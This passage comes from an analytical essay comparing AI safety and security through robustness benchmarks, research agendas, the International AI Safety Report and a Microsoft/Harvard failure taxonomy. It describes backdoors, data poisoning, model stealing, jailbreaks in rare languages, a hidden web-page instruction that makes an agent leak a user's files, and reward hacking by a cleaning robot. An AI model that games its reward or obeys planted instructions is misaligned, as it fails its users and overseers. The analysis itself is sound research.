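A second benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures stability. It alters a picture slightly over more than 30 frames, for example by tilting or brightening it, and counts how often the classifier's prediction changes. One common network's prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time when the picture only grew or shrank a little.

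Hendrycks and Dietterich then tried adversarial logit pairing, a defence that trains a network to give similar outputs for a clean picture and its attacked version. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) had already shown, in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, that the defence failed against attacks under the conditions for which its designers proposed it. Their attack reduced a defended network's accuracy to 0.6%. Yet on a smaller version of ImageNet-P, the predictions of a network with this defence changed 41% less often, and the improvement extended across noise, blur, weather and digital distortions.

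Qi and colleagues cite this result as a reason to judge safety and security separately, and the numbers support that. But the result is hard to reconcile with the view that the two problems are unrelated, because a method designed only to defend against attacks also made a classifier more robust to tilting and changes in brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich called the interaction surprising and wanted researchers to understand it better.

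It also qualifies a suggestion from Ford and colleagues to use Gaussian noise as a quick check on defences. They found that none of the failed defences they examined, including image compression and random resizing, improved accuracy in noise. They reasoned that a defence that doesn't help with noise has probably only interfered with the attack program. Failing the check is a good reason for suspicion, but logit pairing might well have passed it, so the check can't prove that a defence is secure.

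### Results from 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training still makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures. *Generalist++* (2025) presents a method for reducing this loss by training separate learners on ordinary and attacked pictures and combining them. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50, the method raised accuracy on clean pictures from 64.02% to 65.48% and accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks by 0.92 points over ordinary adversarial training. The ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested, which had no defence, was right on 76.1% of clean pictures, so the remaining loss is roughly 11 points. *VanillaBench* (2026) is a benchmark devoted to this loss. The computation needed to generate attacks during training also continues to limit such work on large datasets.

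More researchers now test one model against both kinds of failure, as Ford and colleagues had recommended. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) evaluates a new training method on CIFAR-10 under attack, under the corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich, and on two later collections of natural photographs that the model had not seen. It reports improvements on all of them, including an improvement over ordinary training on the corruptions. We would expect these results if the two kinds of failure had a common cause. But CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and Taori and colleagues found their negative results on ImageNet, so success on CIFAR-10 does not yet overturn them.

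Recent theory is more specific about when resisting attacks conflicts with handling distribution shift. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) studies spurious correlations, in which a classifier relies on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer. For instance, if 95% of the cows in the training data stand on grass, the classifier may learn to recognize grass and then fail on a cow on a beach. Earlier work had described a trade-off between resisting attacks and handling such a shift. The paper finds that the outcome depends on the strength of the spurious correlation and how easily the classifier can separate the features, and that in some conditions training against attacks also helps with the shift. This would explain some of the disagreement among older experiments, which used different data and shifts.

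Models that combine vision with language have a similar weakness. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of such models, those that do well on everyday photographs may degrade sharply on medical images, charts or screenshots. They can also fail to respond to a meaningful change, which is the opposite of a classifier being fooled by a faint pattern. When someone swaps the colours of two objects or edits a number in a chart, the correct answer changes, but the model often gives the old one. A test that only checks whether a model's answer stays the same would count this as robustness.

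The same problem with general claims of robustness has appeared in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of methods varied with the part of the environment that changed, and no method was best throughout. They want researchers to name the changes they tested whenever they call a system robust. A carmaker that followed this advice would publish separate figures for snow, fog and stickers, and for stickers would specify the changes an attacker was allowed to make.

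## "Concrete Problems" and "Unsolved Problems": how safety research came to include attacks

Experiments on image classifiers only partly support the idea that attacks and accidents have a common cause, but researchers may still have practical reasons for putting both in one field. Safety researchers did not always include attacks. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out a research agenda on accidents and left attackers to a neighbouring field. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini et al., 2021) counted attackers among the main problems of safety. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt helped write both agendas.

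### Five ways for a cleaning robot to fail

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind but the finished system causes unexpected harm. Much of the public discussion at the time concerned superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought this led to needless speculation, and looked for problems that researchers could study experimentally with current methods.

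"Concrete Problems" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, and its designers write the formula for the reward, the score it tries to increase. Each of the five problems comes from a different part of the design.

| Problem | Fault in the design | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The reward ignores most of the surroundings | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean |
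| Reward hacking | The reward has an easy solution that defeats its purpose | Switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the true goal is too expensive to do often | Throw out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| Safe exploration | The goal is right, but the robot learns by trying things | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | The goal is right, but the training data do not match the place of use | Clean a factory floor with methods that are safe only in an office |

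None of these failures requires an attacker. Near its end, "Concrete Problems" lists security and abuse as related topics, along with privacy, fairness, transparency and policy. A footnote says that security concerns attacks on a legitimate system, such as a criminal's attempt to fool face recognition, while abuse concerns attacks by a system that a criminal controls, such as a "smart hacker" program he has trained to break into websites. This arrangement combines the two usual rules, using intent to separate accidents from security and abuse, and the direction of harm to separate security from abuse.

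### Knowing when one is out of one's depth

The 2016 agenda devotes a chapter to distribution shift. A cleaning robot trained on factory floors might use harsh chemicals in an office, or wash the office pets with soap because it has never encountered a pet. Amodei and colleagues want a system in new conditions to perform well often, and to recognise when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help. Recognising poor performance matters because a confident error gives no warning. For example, a classifier might make a wrong medical diagnosis with such high confidence that no doctor looks at the case.

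Suppose that training inputs come from a distribution p₀ and the inputs in use from another, p\*. Suppose also that the relation between inputs and correct labels is the same in both, an assumption that statisticians call covariate shift. Engineers can then estimate the average loss in use from their old labelled data, by giving each example a weight:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\left[\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}\;\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

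If 1% of a car's training photographs show snow, but 20% of signs in the country where it drives have snow on them, a snowy photograph gets a weight of 0.20/0.01 = 20 and a clear one gets 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. Only ten of 1,000 labelled photographs show snow, and one extra mistake among them raises the estimated error rate by two percentage points. The estimate becomes less reliable as the two distributions move apart, and if the training set contains no snow at all, reweighting cannot work. Amodei and colleagues add that engineers cannot test the assumption about labels, so a system that depends on it could fail silently.

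"Concrete Problems" also describes a less demanding approach, in which engineers estimate only how often a model is wrong on new, unlabelled data. They would then at least find out if the model was useless in snow. Another option is to train on several distributions at once, which one of the paper's authors had found to help speech recognisers with unfamiliar recordings.

The chapter's methods suit changes in conditions such as weather, which does not react to the classifier, but they were not designed for attackers. An attacker chooses the test distribution p\* after the engineers have finished and can fill it with inputs that both the model and its warning system handle badly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) later turned several of the 2016 problems, including distributional shift, into small test environments for learning agents. Two standard algorithms learned to collect the visible reward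 quite well there but failed where that reward differed from what the designers wanted, because neither had a mechanism for detecting the difference.

### Adversarial examples without an attacker

Adversarial examples do appear in the 2016 agenda, but under reward hacking. "A clean office" is an abstract idea, so designers of a cleaning robot might train a neural network to rate cleanliness from camera images and use its output as the reward. Because such networks have adversarial examples, a robot that keeps searching for higher reward may eventually arrange the room, or its own view of the room, so that the network rates an office as clean when a person would call it messy. Amodei and colleagues write that the learning system has "an adversarial relationship with its reward function". They suggest remedies including adversarial training for the network that computes the reward, and a sandbox,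 a computer security technique that would isolate the robot from its reward signal.

The robot searches for inputs that produce the largest response from a network, which is mathematically what an attacker does, although nobody in this example is malicious. Testing the network on typical offices reveals little about what such a search will find. Part of accident research therefore needed worst-case methods from the beginning, five years before "Unsolved Problems" expanded the agenda to include malicious actors.

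### Sorting by what one can do about a hazard

Hendrycks and colleagues define their field as machine learning research that aims to make adoption of the technology more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term risks and rare, extreme ones. The definition does not mention intent. They divide the field by what researchers can do about hazards:

- Robustness: withstanding hazards.
- Monitoring: identifying hazards.
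- Alignment: steering systems so that they are less hazardous in themselves.
- Systemic Safety: reducing hazards in the setting where people use a system. Earlier versions of the paper called this area "External Safety".

An appendix explains the division with a wet floor. In this account, the risk from a hazard is a product:

$$\text{risk} = \text{prevalence of the hazard} \times \text{exposure to it} \times \text{harm it does}$$

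A fan that dries a wet floor reduces the prevalence of the hazard, which corresponds to systemic safety. A warning sign reduces exposure to the hazard, which corresponds to monitoring. Young adults suffer less from a fall than old people, which corresponds to robustness. Khlaaf multiplies probability by severity, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues split the probability in two so that each factor has its own remedy.

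Calculating risk as a product of factors is less helpful when there is an attacker, because the factors are no longer independent. An attacker can respond to a defense, whereas a floor does not get wetter when people buy better shoes. If a carmaker makes its classifier immune to half of all stickers, a vandal may lose interest, and the risk then falls by more than half. But he may instead switch to the stickers that still work, and then the risk hardly falls at all.

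### Rare events and adversaries under one heading

The first half of Robustness is about "Black Swans", extreme events outside a system's previous experience. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading programs overreacted to odd market movements and to one another, and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. Even stop signs have a long tail of rare cases, as Hendrycks and colleagues show. A sign may be tilted, half hidden or made of lights, and a driver should sometimes ignore one, such as one on an open gate or upside down in a traffic officer's hand. Petabytes of driving data had not solved this problem. Human-level performance would not be enough either, since groups of people coped badly with the financial crisis of 2008 and with COVID-19. "Unsolved Problems" calls for benchmarks with "wild" shifts that cause large drops in accuracy, and for simulated environments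 in which sudden shocks change everything that follows.

In the second half, which covers attackers, they mainly call for a broader definition of an attack. Like Gilmer and colleagues in 2018, they object that most research allows an attacker only small changes to an image. A malicious program, for instance, has to get past the detector but does not have to resemble a harmless program. They accept that simple problems help a field to progress, but warn against paying too much attention to any one of them.

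A defender may not know the type of attack in advance. Adversarial training needs a set of permitted alterations to search, and engineers have no such set for an attack they haven't foreseen. They are then in much the same position as engineers preparing for a rare event nobody has described. This similarity seems to be the best reason for placing the two halves side by side.

A more realistic threat model makes the attacker stronger in some ways, but it can also favour the defender. Many experiments give the attacker a full copy of the network, but if a company keeps its model private, he can only submit inputs and see the outputs, and the company may be able to limit or detect his queries. A sticker that fools one of a car's cameras may look inconsistent from another. Defences could also adapt while the system is in use, rather than stay fixed while the attacker learns.

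Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that researchers might unify work on Black Swans with work on adversarial robustness, because a system that withstands an adversarial worst case may also do better in a random one. A year earlier, however, Taori and colleagues had found almost no correlation between resistance to attack and robustness on new photographs. In a table of hazards in their own appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues credit work on Black Swans with reducing harm from long tails but not from adversaries, and work on adversarial robustness with the reverse. They add that a future attacker might strike during a rare event, or create one.

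In the same table, six of the twelve research problems help against "adversaries and deception", including at least one in each of the four areas. Hendrycks and colleagues rate only adversarial robustness as hardly neglected, because it was already among the ten most popular topics at leading conferences. By this rating, a newcomer who wanted to do the most good would do better to choose robustness to unforeseen attackers or the use of machine learning in cybersecurity.

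### Backdoors and break-ins

A backdoor is a hidden weakness that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model behaves normally almost all the time but misbehaves when the attacker supplies a trigger. In one example from Hendrycks and colleagues, a face recognition system that controls a building's door admits anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery. The attacker can alter the model's weights directly, or upload a few poisoned pictures, sentences or pieces of code to public websites and wait for a developer to collect them as training data. Since many companies adapt models that someone else has trained, a backdoor in one model can spread to many others.

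A backdoor is a security problem by both intent and direction of harm, but "Unsolved Problems" places it under Monitoring because the model's owner first has to discover that it exists. The same section covers emergent capabilities, which are abilities that nobody planned. Larger versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, could do arithmetic, although nobody had trained them specifically for it. Only the backdoor is deliberate, but in both cases the model can do something that its owner does not know about and that ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal. A tool that searches models for hidden behaviour could help with both. Researchers can also practise detecting emergent capabilities by planting a known behaviour in a model and checking whether their detector finds it.

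Monitoring also includes watching for malicious users. Anomaly detectors, programs that flag unusual inputs or behaviour, can alert operators to both faults and new kinds of misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that misuse is harder to detect, because people who misuse a system may try to hide it.

Cyberattacks belong to Systemic Safety because they reach a model through its surroundings. An attacker may take control of an autonomous system through a flaw in the software around it, without fooling the model, or may steal a model that its developers thought too dangerous to release. The section also covers attacks that use AI, which Amodei and colleagues had called abuse. Hendrycks and colleagues propose using machine learning to defend against all of these attacks, for instance to detect intruders, find flaws in code and eventually repair them. They recommend work that is clearly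 defensive, since a tool for finding flaws could also help an attacker.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the two agendas as complementary and notes that the second adds monitoring and systemic effects. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) makes "safety and security" part of a single problem, with the four areas of the 2021 agenda as the main approaches to it. Under systemic safety, it recommends traditional software security, so that AI systems run in secure environments on trustworthy code. This is more conventional than using AI to defend computers, and many security engineers would probably prioritize it.

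### The International AI Safety Report

Governments also adopted a broad meaning of safety. The declaration from their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England named misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity among the safety risks of the most advanced AI. The summit also led to a regular scientific assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*, under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first edition (Bengio, 2025), written with 96 experts, sorted the risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task) into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) kept the three categories but covered fewer subjects.

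| Category | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals, manipulation of public opinion, cyber offence, biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability, bias, loss of control | Reliability, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour markets, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | Labour markets, human autonomy |

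The second edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to other bodies. It kept all four headings under malicious use, so the narrower scope did not shift the report back towards accidents. One of those risks, cyberattacks, has also become much less hypothetical. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues called the severity of automated cyberattacks speculative. By the second edition, an AI agent had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition, and criminal groups were using AI in their operations.

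The meaning of "systemic" has changed since the 2021 agenda, where it referred to the software and institutions around a model. In the International AI Safety Report, it refers to the effects of wide use on society. Cyberattacks therefore fall under systemic safety in the agenda and under malicious use in the report.

The glossary of the 2026 edition defines safety as an AI system being "unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system ...". It defines security as resilience to technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of the model's source code. The definitions thus separate harm done by the system from harm done to it. The first edition made the same distinction. Lin and colleagues quote its definition of security, which has the same wording, and its statement that safety includes keeping AI from "being used for nefarious purposes".

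The definition of robustness crosses that line. Bengio and colleagues define a robust system as one that behaves safely in a wide range of circumstances, including when malicious users deliberately try to make it act harmfully. A jailbreak is therefore a failure of robustness, and robustness is a kind of safety. They define tampering separately as secret interference during development, which includes backdoors. They describe adversarial training as a technique for making models "more reliable", a word they otherwise use when discussing malfunctions.

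An attack on an AI system is harder to place in one of the three risk categories. Suppose a stranger hides an instruction in a web page, and an AI agent reads the page and sends him its user's private files. The glossary defines malicious use as using something to cause harm intentionally, which the stranger arguably does. It defines a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended, which describes the agent's behaviour equally well. The category of cyberattacks does not resolve this, because it covers what attackers do with AI. Bengio and colleagues discuss jailbreaks at length in the chapter on risk management, among the limitations of technical safeguards. There, an attack is a reason a protection against some other harm might fail. This makes sense for a report about harm to society, but a reader who looks only at the list of risks could miss that attackers can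 turn a well-meaning user's own system against them.

### The umbrella and the toolboxes

Hendrycks and colleagues give the clearest argument for a broad definition when they compare their four areas to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a hazard must get through every slice to do harm. A system with well-chosen goals may still go wrong in a situation nobody foresaw, an attacker may still fool it, and someone may still break into the computer it runs on. A team responsible for preventing harm cannot ignore any of these. They also argue for starting early, using the Internet as an example. Its designers had neither safety nor security in mind, and engineers have been adding security measures for decades without finishing the job.

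A second argument is that the two kinds of work share methods. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that chatbots are more likely to act harmfully in languages that are rare in their training data. They also list a jailbreak in which the attacker makes a forbidden request in one of these languages, such as Swahili. The first problem is a case of distribution shift, and the attack exploits the same weakness, so better safety training in Swahili should reduce both.

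Lin and colleagues object to the broad use of "safety" in research, funding and regulation. They want narrower terms there because accidents and attacks call for different "toolboxes". A checksum, for example, catches random transmission errors but not deliberate forgery. They fear that calling everything safety will make research lose focus and lead policies to address the wrong problem. They accept the broad usage in public discussion and high-level policy, and trace it to early writers on superintelligence, who used "safety" to mean protecting humanity from powerful machines, whatever the cause of the danger.

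Backdoors partly support the objection. Hendrycks and colleagues propose better detectors, methods for cleaning a compromised model, and contests between attackers and auditors, all of which involve examining or repairing models and data. A security engineer would probably first ask who could change the training data or the weights, then restrict access and require digital signatures. These measures need no machine learning, which may be why they are missing from an agenda for machine learning researchers. Classifying backdoors under Monitoring makes such measures easy to overlook.

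But the boundary that Lin and colleagues prefer does not separate the tools cleanly either. By their definitions, reward hacking is a safety problem, since nobody intends any harm. Yet a designer who checked the reward network only on typical offices would be relying on the equivalent of a checksum, which fails against an opponent that adapts to it. A learning system can adapt in this way without any malice. Hendrycks and colleagues write that networks which stand in for human goals must become more "adversarially robust", because another network optimised to maximise their output will find and exploit their errors. It therefore seems more useful to choose a tool by asking whether anything is searching for the system's weaknesses than by asking whether anyone means harm.

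Read this way, the two positions conflict less than they seem to. The broad definition helps a safety team decide what to consider, but it is a poor guide to how to test each item. "Unsolved Problems" largely respects this distinction, with separate sections and research proposals for Black Swans and adversaries. The trouble Lin and colleagues expect arises when someone reduces the whole subject to one score.

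### What safety benchmarks leave out

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard tests that let developers compare models. It defined AI safety broadly, as the effort to prevent or mitigate harm from AI systems. In 166 of the benchmarks, the main or only result was the share of tests that a model passed or failed.

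To make such results more informative, Yu and colleagues suggest taking into account how often each kind of request occurs in real conversations:

$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

In their example, the model Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of test requests for hateful or toxic content, and such requests made up 0.14% of a large collection of real conversations. Multiplying the 4.9% failure rate by that prevalence gives about seven harmful answers per 100,000 requests. For self-harm the figure is about one per 100,000. These figures help a company estimate how much harm ordinary use will cause, but they have little bearing on an attacker, who chooses the prevalence himself. If he sends only hateful requests and each has an independent 4.9% chance of success, he will need about twenty attempts on average. The formula is suited to accidents,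 although the benchmarks it would be applied to often test for attacks.

Yu and colleagues also looked at which risks the benchmarks cover. They sorted the risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them.

| Kind of risk | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Bias in fixed templates, jailbreaks from a fixed list | 170 |
| Known unknowns | New variants of a familiar attack, found by automated search | 33 |
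| Unknown knowns | Distribution shift | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Herd behaviour among several AI agents | 2 |

"Unknown knowns" are problems that machine learning researchers have documented well but that designers of safety tests seldom consider. Distribution shift is the clearest case. It was one of the five original accident problems in 2016, but ten years later only five of 210 safety benchmarks covered it or any other unknown known. Jailbreaks, which no one had heard of in 2016, are now a standard subject of these benchmarks. Testing against a fixed list of jailbreaks does little for security either, because a real attacker would try others.

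Yu and colleagues recommend that designers count distribution shift as a safety concern as well as a limit on performance, as the CARNOVEL benchmark already does. They recommend the same for distorted judgements by data labellers and for test questions that have leaked into the training data, both familiar problems. Reclassifying these problems is meant to change who has to act on them. A developer who regards a chatbot's worse behaviour in Swahili as a matter of safety rather than quality has a reason to test for it before release instead of leaving it for the next version.

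## The Microsoft and Harvard list of failures: sorting by intent

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists both attacks and accidents and sorts them by intent. Its five authors worked at Microsoft, Harvard Law School and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. Researchers can put attacks and accidents in one agenda without deciding who should deal with each, but a company that runs machine learning systems has to decide, often on the day something breaks.

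### Eleven attacks and six accidents

Siva Kumar and colleagues counted more than 200 papers on attacks against machine learning written in two years, and engineers, lawyers and policymakers could not keep up. Microsoft also blamed inconsistent vocabulary for the difficulty in its announcement of the list, *Finding a common language to describe AI security threats* (2019). When Siva Kumar and colleagues discussed an early version of the list with teams across Microsoft and 23 outside partners, they noticed that software developers and lawyers tended to picture any machine learning failure as a conventional computer attack, such as data theft.

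The Microsoft and Harvard list defines an intentional failure as one that an active adversary causes, for example to get a wrong classification, infer private training data or steal the algorithm. In an unintentional failure, the system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". That describes reward hacking well, but it poorly describes a car that reads a foggy stop sign as a speed limit, because the car's reading is wrong. The definition covers the car only if "formally correct" means that the program ran as written, and then it also covers a classifier that an attacker fools with a sticker, which is an intentional failure.

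The list of intentional failures has eleven entries:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Breaks an access rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Alters an input to get the answer he wants | No |
| Poisoning | Contaminates the training data | No |
| Model inversion | Recovers private features of the data through queries | No |
| Membership inference | Finds out whether a record was in the training data | No |
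| Model stealing | Rebuilds the model from its answers | No |
| Reprogramming | Makes the model perform a different task | No |
| Physical adversarial example | Fools the model with a real object, such as specially printed glasses | No |
| Malicious provider | Recovers a customer's training data | Yes |
| Supply chain attack | Tampers with a model that others download | Yes |
| Backdoor | Plants a hidden trigger during training | Yes |
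| Software exploit | Uses an ordinary bug in the code around the model | Yes |

The six unintentional failures are reward hacking, side effects, distributional shift, natural adversarial examples, common corruptions and incomplete testing. Siva Kumar and colleagues record whether each attack damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. For every unintentional failure they write "safety of the system" instead, so no entry can concern both safety and security.

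Sorting by intent splits robustness failures into attacks and accidents. If an attacker adds noise to an X-ray and the classifier's finding changes from normal to abnormal, that is a perturbation attack. Noise that nobody added on purpose is a common corruption, as are fog and tilted images. The list's example of distributional shift comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where two agents learned to avoid lava but failed once the experimenters moved it slightly.

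Natural adversarial examples fit the rule least well. Engineers find them by hard negative mining, searching ordinary inputs for ones the model gets wrong. Siva Kumar and colleagues call the failure unintentional because no attacker has altered the input. But a spammer could run the same search and send whichever unaltered picture gets past the filter, which would be an intentional attack using a method that matches an entry on the list of unintentional failures.

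### Attackers who break no rule

The column on access is the most unusual part of the list. In seven of the eleven attacks, the attacker needs no privileges beyond those of an ordinary user. Researchers copied a credit-risk model on the BigML service in ten minutes with 1,150 permitted queries. Others added malicious records, at a rate of 8%, to the training data of a model that sets doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients. An attacker who designs a sticker for a road sign needs no access to the carmaker's computers.

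This matters to lawyers because computer crime laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mainly cover access without authorisation. It also matters to security staff, who commonly look for stolen passwords and misused accounts and would find neither here. A company that treated only unauthorised access as a security matter would leave most of these attacks to people outside its security team.

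The four "yes" answers are less firm than they appear in the table. A malicious provider's contract may give it access to the customer's model, in which case it breaks no access rule. For supply chain attacks, Siva Kumar and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether a website that hosts models neglects its duty of care if it fails to check them for tampering, and whether a developer who unknowingly uses a corrupted model is liable to customers. These questions were practical, since one popular collection had 22 models without a hash, the digital fingerprint that lets a user check that a file is unchanged.

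### One misread sign in both lists

Suppose a car classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and its engineers have only the camera image and the wrong label. The failure could fit at least seven of the seventeen entries, and each requires a different first step.

| Cause of the error | Entry | List | A sensible first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sticker designed to fool the classifier | Physical adversarial example | Intentional | Test the classifier against similar stickers |
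| A sticker that sets off a fault planted in training | Backdoor | Intentional | Replace the model and investigate its supplier |
| Mislabelled signs that an outsider slipped into the training data | Poisoning | Intentional | Trace and remove the data |
| Snow on the sign | Common corruption | Unintentional | Train and test with snow |
| A foreign design missing from the training data | Distributional shift | Unintentional | Collect local signs |
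| An ordinary sign that the classifier happens to get wrong | Natural adversarial example | Unintentional | Search for similar errors |
| A half-hidden sign, which nobody had tested | Incomplete testing | Unintentional | Widen the road tests |

Intent is only a rough guide to the remedy. Both stickers are deliberate and could look alike in the photograph, but a carmaker with a backdoored model needs a new model and perhaps a new supplier. Poisoned labels require much the same data cleaning as labels that a tired worker got wrong.

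"Incomplete testing" also differs from the other entries because it describes what the developer failed to do, not what caused the error. It could accompany any of them. Siva Kumar and colleagues illustrate it with Gilmer and colleagues' example of a stop sign knocked down by the wind. If a vandal knocks the sign down, the failure is deliberate but matches none of the eleven attacks well.

### What Microsoft did with the list

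Microsoft changed its software development process across the company. Engineers who build machine learning systems now have a threat model to work through before deploying them. The company also extended its "bug bar", a scale for rating the severity of software flaws, to cover machine learning vulnerabilities. Security staff can therefore rate a reported poisoning attack on the same scale as a conventional flaw and follow a similar response plan.

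Both procedures are designed for attacks. A threat model describes an attacker's goals and knowledge, and a failure caused by fog has no attacker. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe no comparable procedure for the six unintentional failures. This is understandable, since Microsoft already had a security organisation with forms and ratings that the new attacks could fit into. But as a result, the list a failure was placed on affected how much follow-up it received.

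The follow-up work also began with attacks. In 2020 Microsoft, the research organisation MITRE and 11 other organisations produced the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which covers security failures. Microsoft later published a list of failures for systems that act on a user's behalf. It now wants security professionals and machine learning engineers to design for both safety and security, according to *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025).

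### Where the checksum comparison holds

Lin and colleagues also use intent to separate safety from security. They add that a security problem requires a valuable asset, an adversary who acts on purpose, and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit. They therefore count performance under natural distribution shift as safety, comparing it to a building that withstands storms. They count resistance to adversarial examples as security, comparing it to a tamper-proof lock.

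Their main illustration is the message that Alice protects with either a checksum or a message authentication code. Some typical numbers show how large the difference is. If noise garbles the message thoroughly, a 32-bit checksum misses the damage about once in 4.3 billion cases. Eve, who simply recomputes it, succeeds every time. Against a code with a 128-bit tag and a secret key, she can do little better than guess:

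$$P(\text{noise passes checksum}) \approx 2^{-32}, \qquad P(\text{Eve passes checksum}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{Eve passes code}) \approx 2^{-128}$$

The first two probabilities have close counterparts in a classifier's error rates on noisy pictures and on pictures an attacker prepared, but the third has no good counterpart.

The authentication code works because Alice and Bob share a secret, and because Bob only has to check whether the message has changed. A car has to work out what a sign means even when rust, snow or a poster over its lower half has changed how it looks. A road authority could fit signs with transmitters that send a digitally signed code, but then the car would be checking the code instead of recognising the sign.

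Almost any change to a message makes its tag wrong, so Alice can use the authentication code to detect both noise and forgery. Carmakers have no equivalent defense against both accidents and attacks. In experiments by Ford and colleagues, adversarial training made a classifier harder to attack but less accurate in fog.

Cryptography works as the comparison suggests against some of the attacks on the Microsoft and Harvard list. A signature on a model file lets users detect tampering with the download, and a signature on a software update lets a car reject a forged one. In both cases, the attacker breaks an access rule. Cryptography helps much less with the seven attacks that break no such rule, because it can confirm who sent a picture but not whether the picture is meant to fool the model.

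The two fields also share more tools than the comparison implies, since developers use training and filtering for both. In lecture slides from October 2025, Lin and colleagues consider a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. They recommend better training if the cause is a flaw in the model, and checking and filtering inputs if it is a jailbreak. Yet their paper lists content filters among the mechanisms for safety and adversarial training among those for security.

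### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States, on 23 March 2016. Tay picked up language from the people it talked to on Twitter and two messaging services. Within a day it was posting praise of Hitler and abuse of feminists, and Microsoft withdrew it. CNN (2016) reported that users had quickly discovered that Tay would repeat whatever they wrote after "repeat after me". Others got it to agree with hateful statements.

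Microsoft had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay. The company attributed the bot's failure to "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, according to a statement preserved in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. Siva Kumar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Microsoft, later listed Tay as a case of poisoning, reasoning that users' conversations had served as training data and tainted later conversations.

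Poisoning explains only part of what happened. A bot that repeats a sentence on command has not learned anything, and the repeat function worked as designed. Microsoft had apparently not tested the bot against a crowd of hostile users, so "incomplete testing", which is listed as an unintentional failure, fits at least as well.

Other classifications of Tay disagree too. NIST's *AI Incident Database* slides separate unintentional harms, misuse and security incidents, and appear to put Tay among the security incidents. But in the database's own record, *Incident 6*, an automatic classifier has labeled the cause as the AI and the intent as "unintentional". An older set of labels on the same page marks Tay as a failure of specification, robustness and assurance. The database's Japanese copy of the record lists the cause as "Human".

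The disagreement is partly about whose intent counts. The users got what they wanted, but Microsoft did not. Anyone who sees the users as the cause will call the failure intentional, and anyone who sees the bot or its developer as the cause will probably call it unintentional. A rule based on intent therefore needs another rule for choosing the actor.

### Curious users and unknown causes

Some of Tay's users presumably wanted to embarrass Microsoft, and others wanted to see what the bot would do. Lin and colleagues allow for such differences in their slides by arranging causes along a line from pure accident to pure attack. Natural failures, design flaws and negligence are on the safety side, and adversarial use and targeted attacks are on the security side. A curious user who tries a known trick would be classed under "adversarial use", although he means no harm.

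Two of their cases help show what "intent" has to mean. In 2015 hackers took control of a Jeep's steering and brakes over the internet, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The hackers were demonstrating the flaw, with a *WIRED* reporter in the car, and did not want to hurt anyone. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car failed to detect a pedestrian properly and killed her. Someone had deliberately disabled its emergency braking, but nobody wanted the crash. Lin and colleagues class the Jeep as security and the Uber as safety. This makes sense if the test is whether someone wanted the system to fail, but not if it is whether someone was malicious or did something on purpose.

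That version of the rule classifies curious users fairly well. People who goaded Tay for fun wanted its safeguards to fail, so they count as attackers. A teenager who puts a band's logo on a stop sign doesn't want any safeguards to fail, so any resulting error is an accident.

Sorting by intent is much less useful when nobody yet knows the cause of a failure. A hospital might report that its software has started to misread X-rays. Lin and colleagues would call this a safety failure if the cause was a flaw in the images, and a security failure if someone had poisoned the training data. The hospital has to choose investigators before it can apply this rule, because it needs them to find the cause.

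One way round this is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that the failure is an attack, C the extra cost of treating an attack as an accident, and c the extra cost of treating an accident as an attack. The hospital should call in security staff first if

$$p\,C > (1-p)\,c$$

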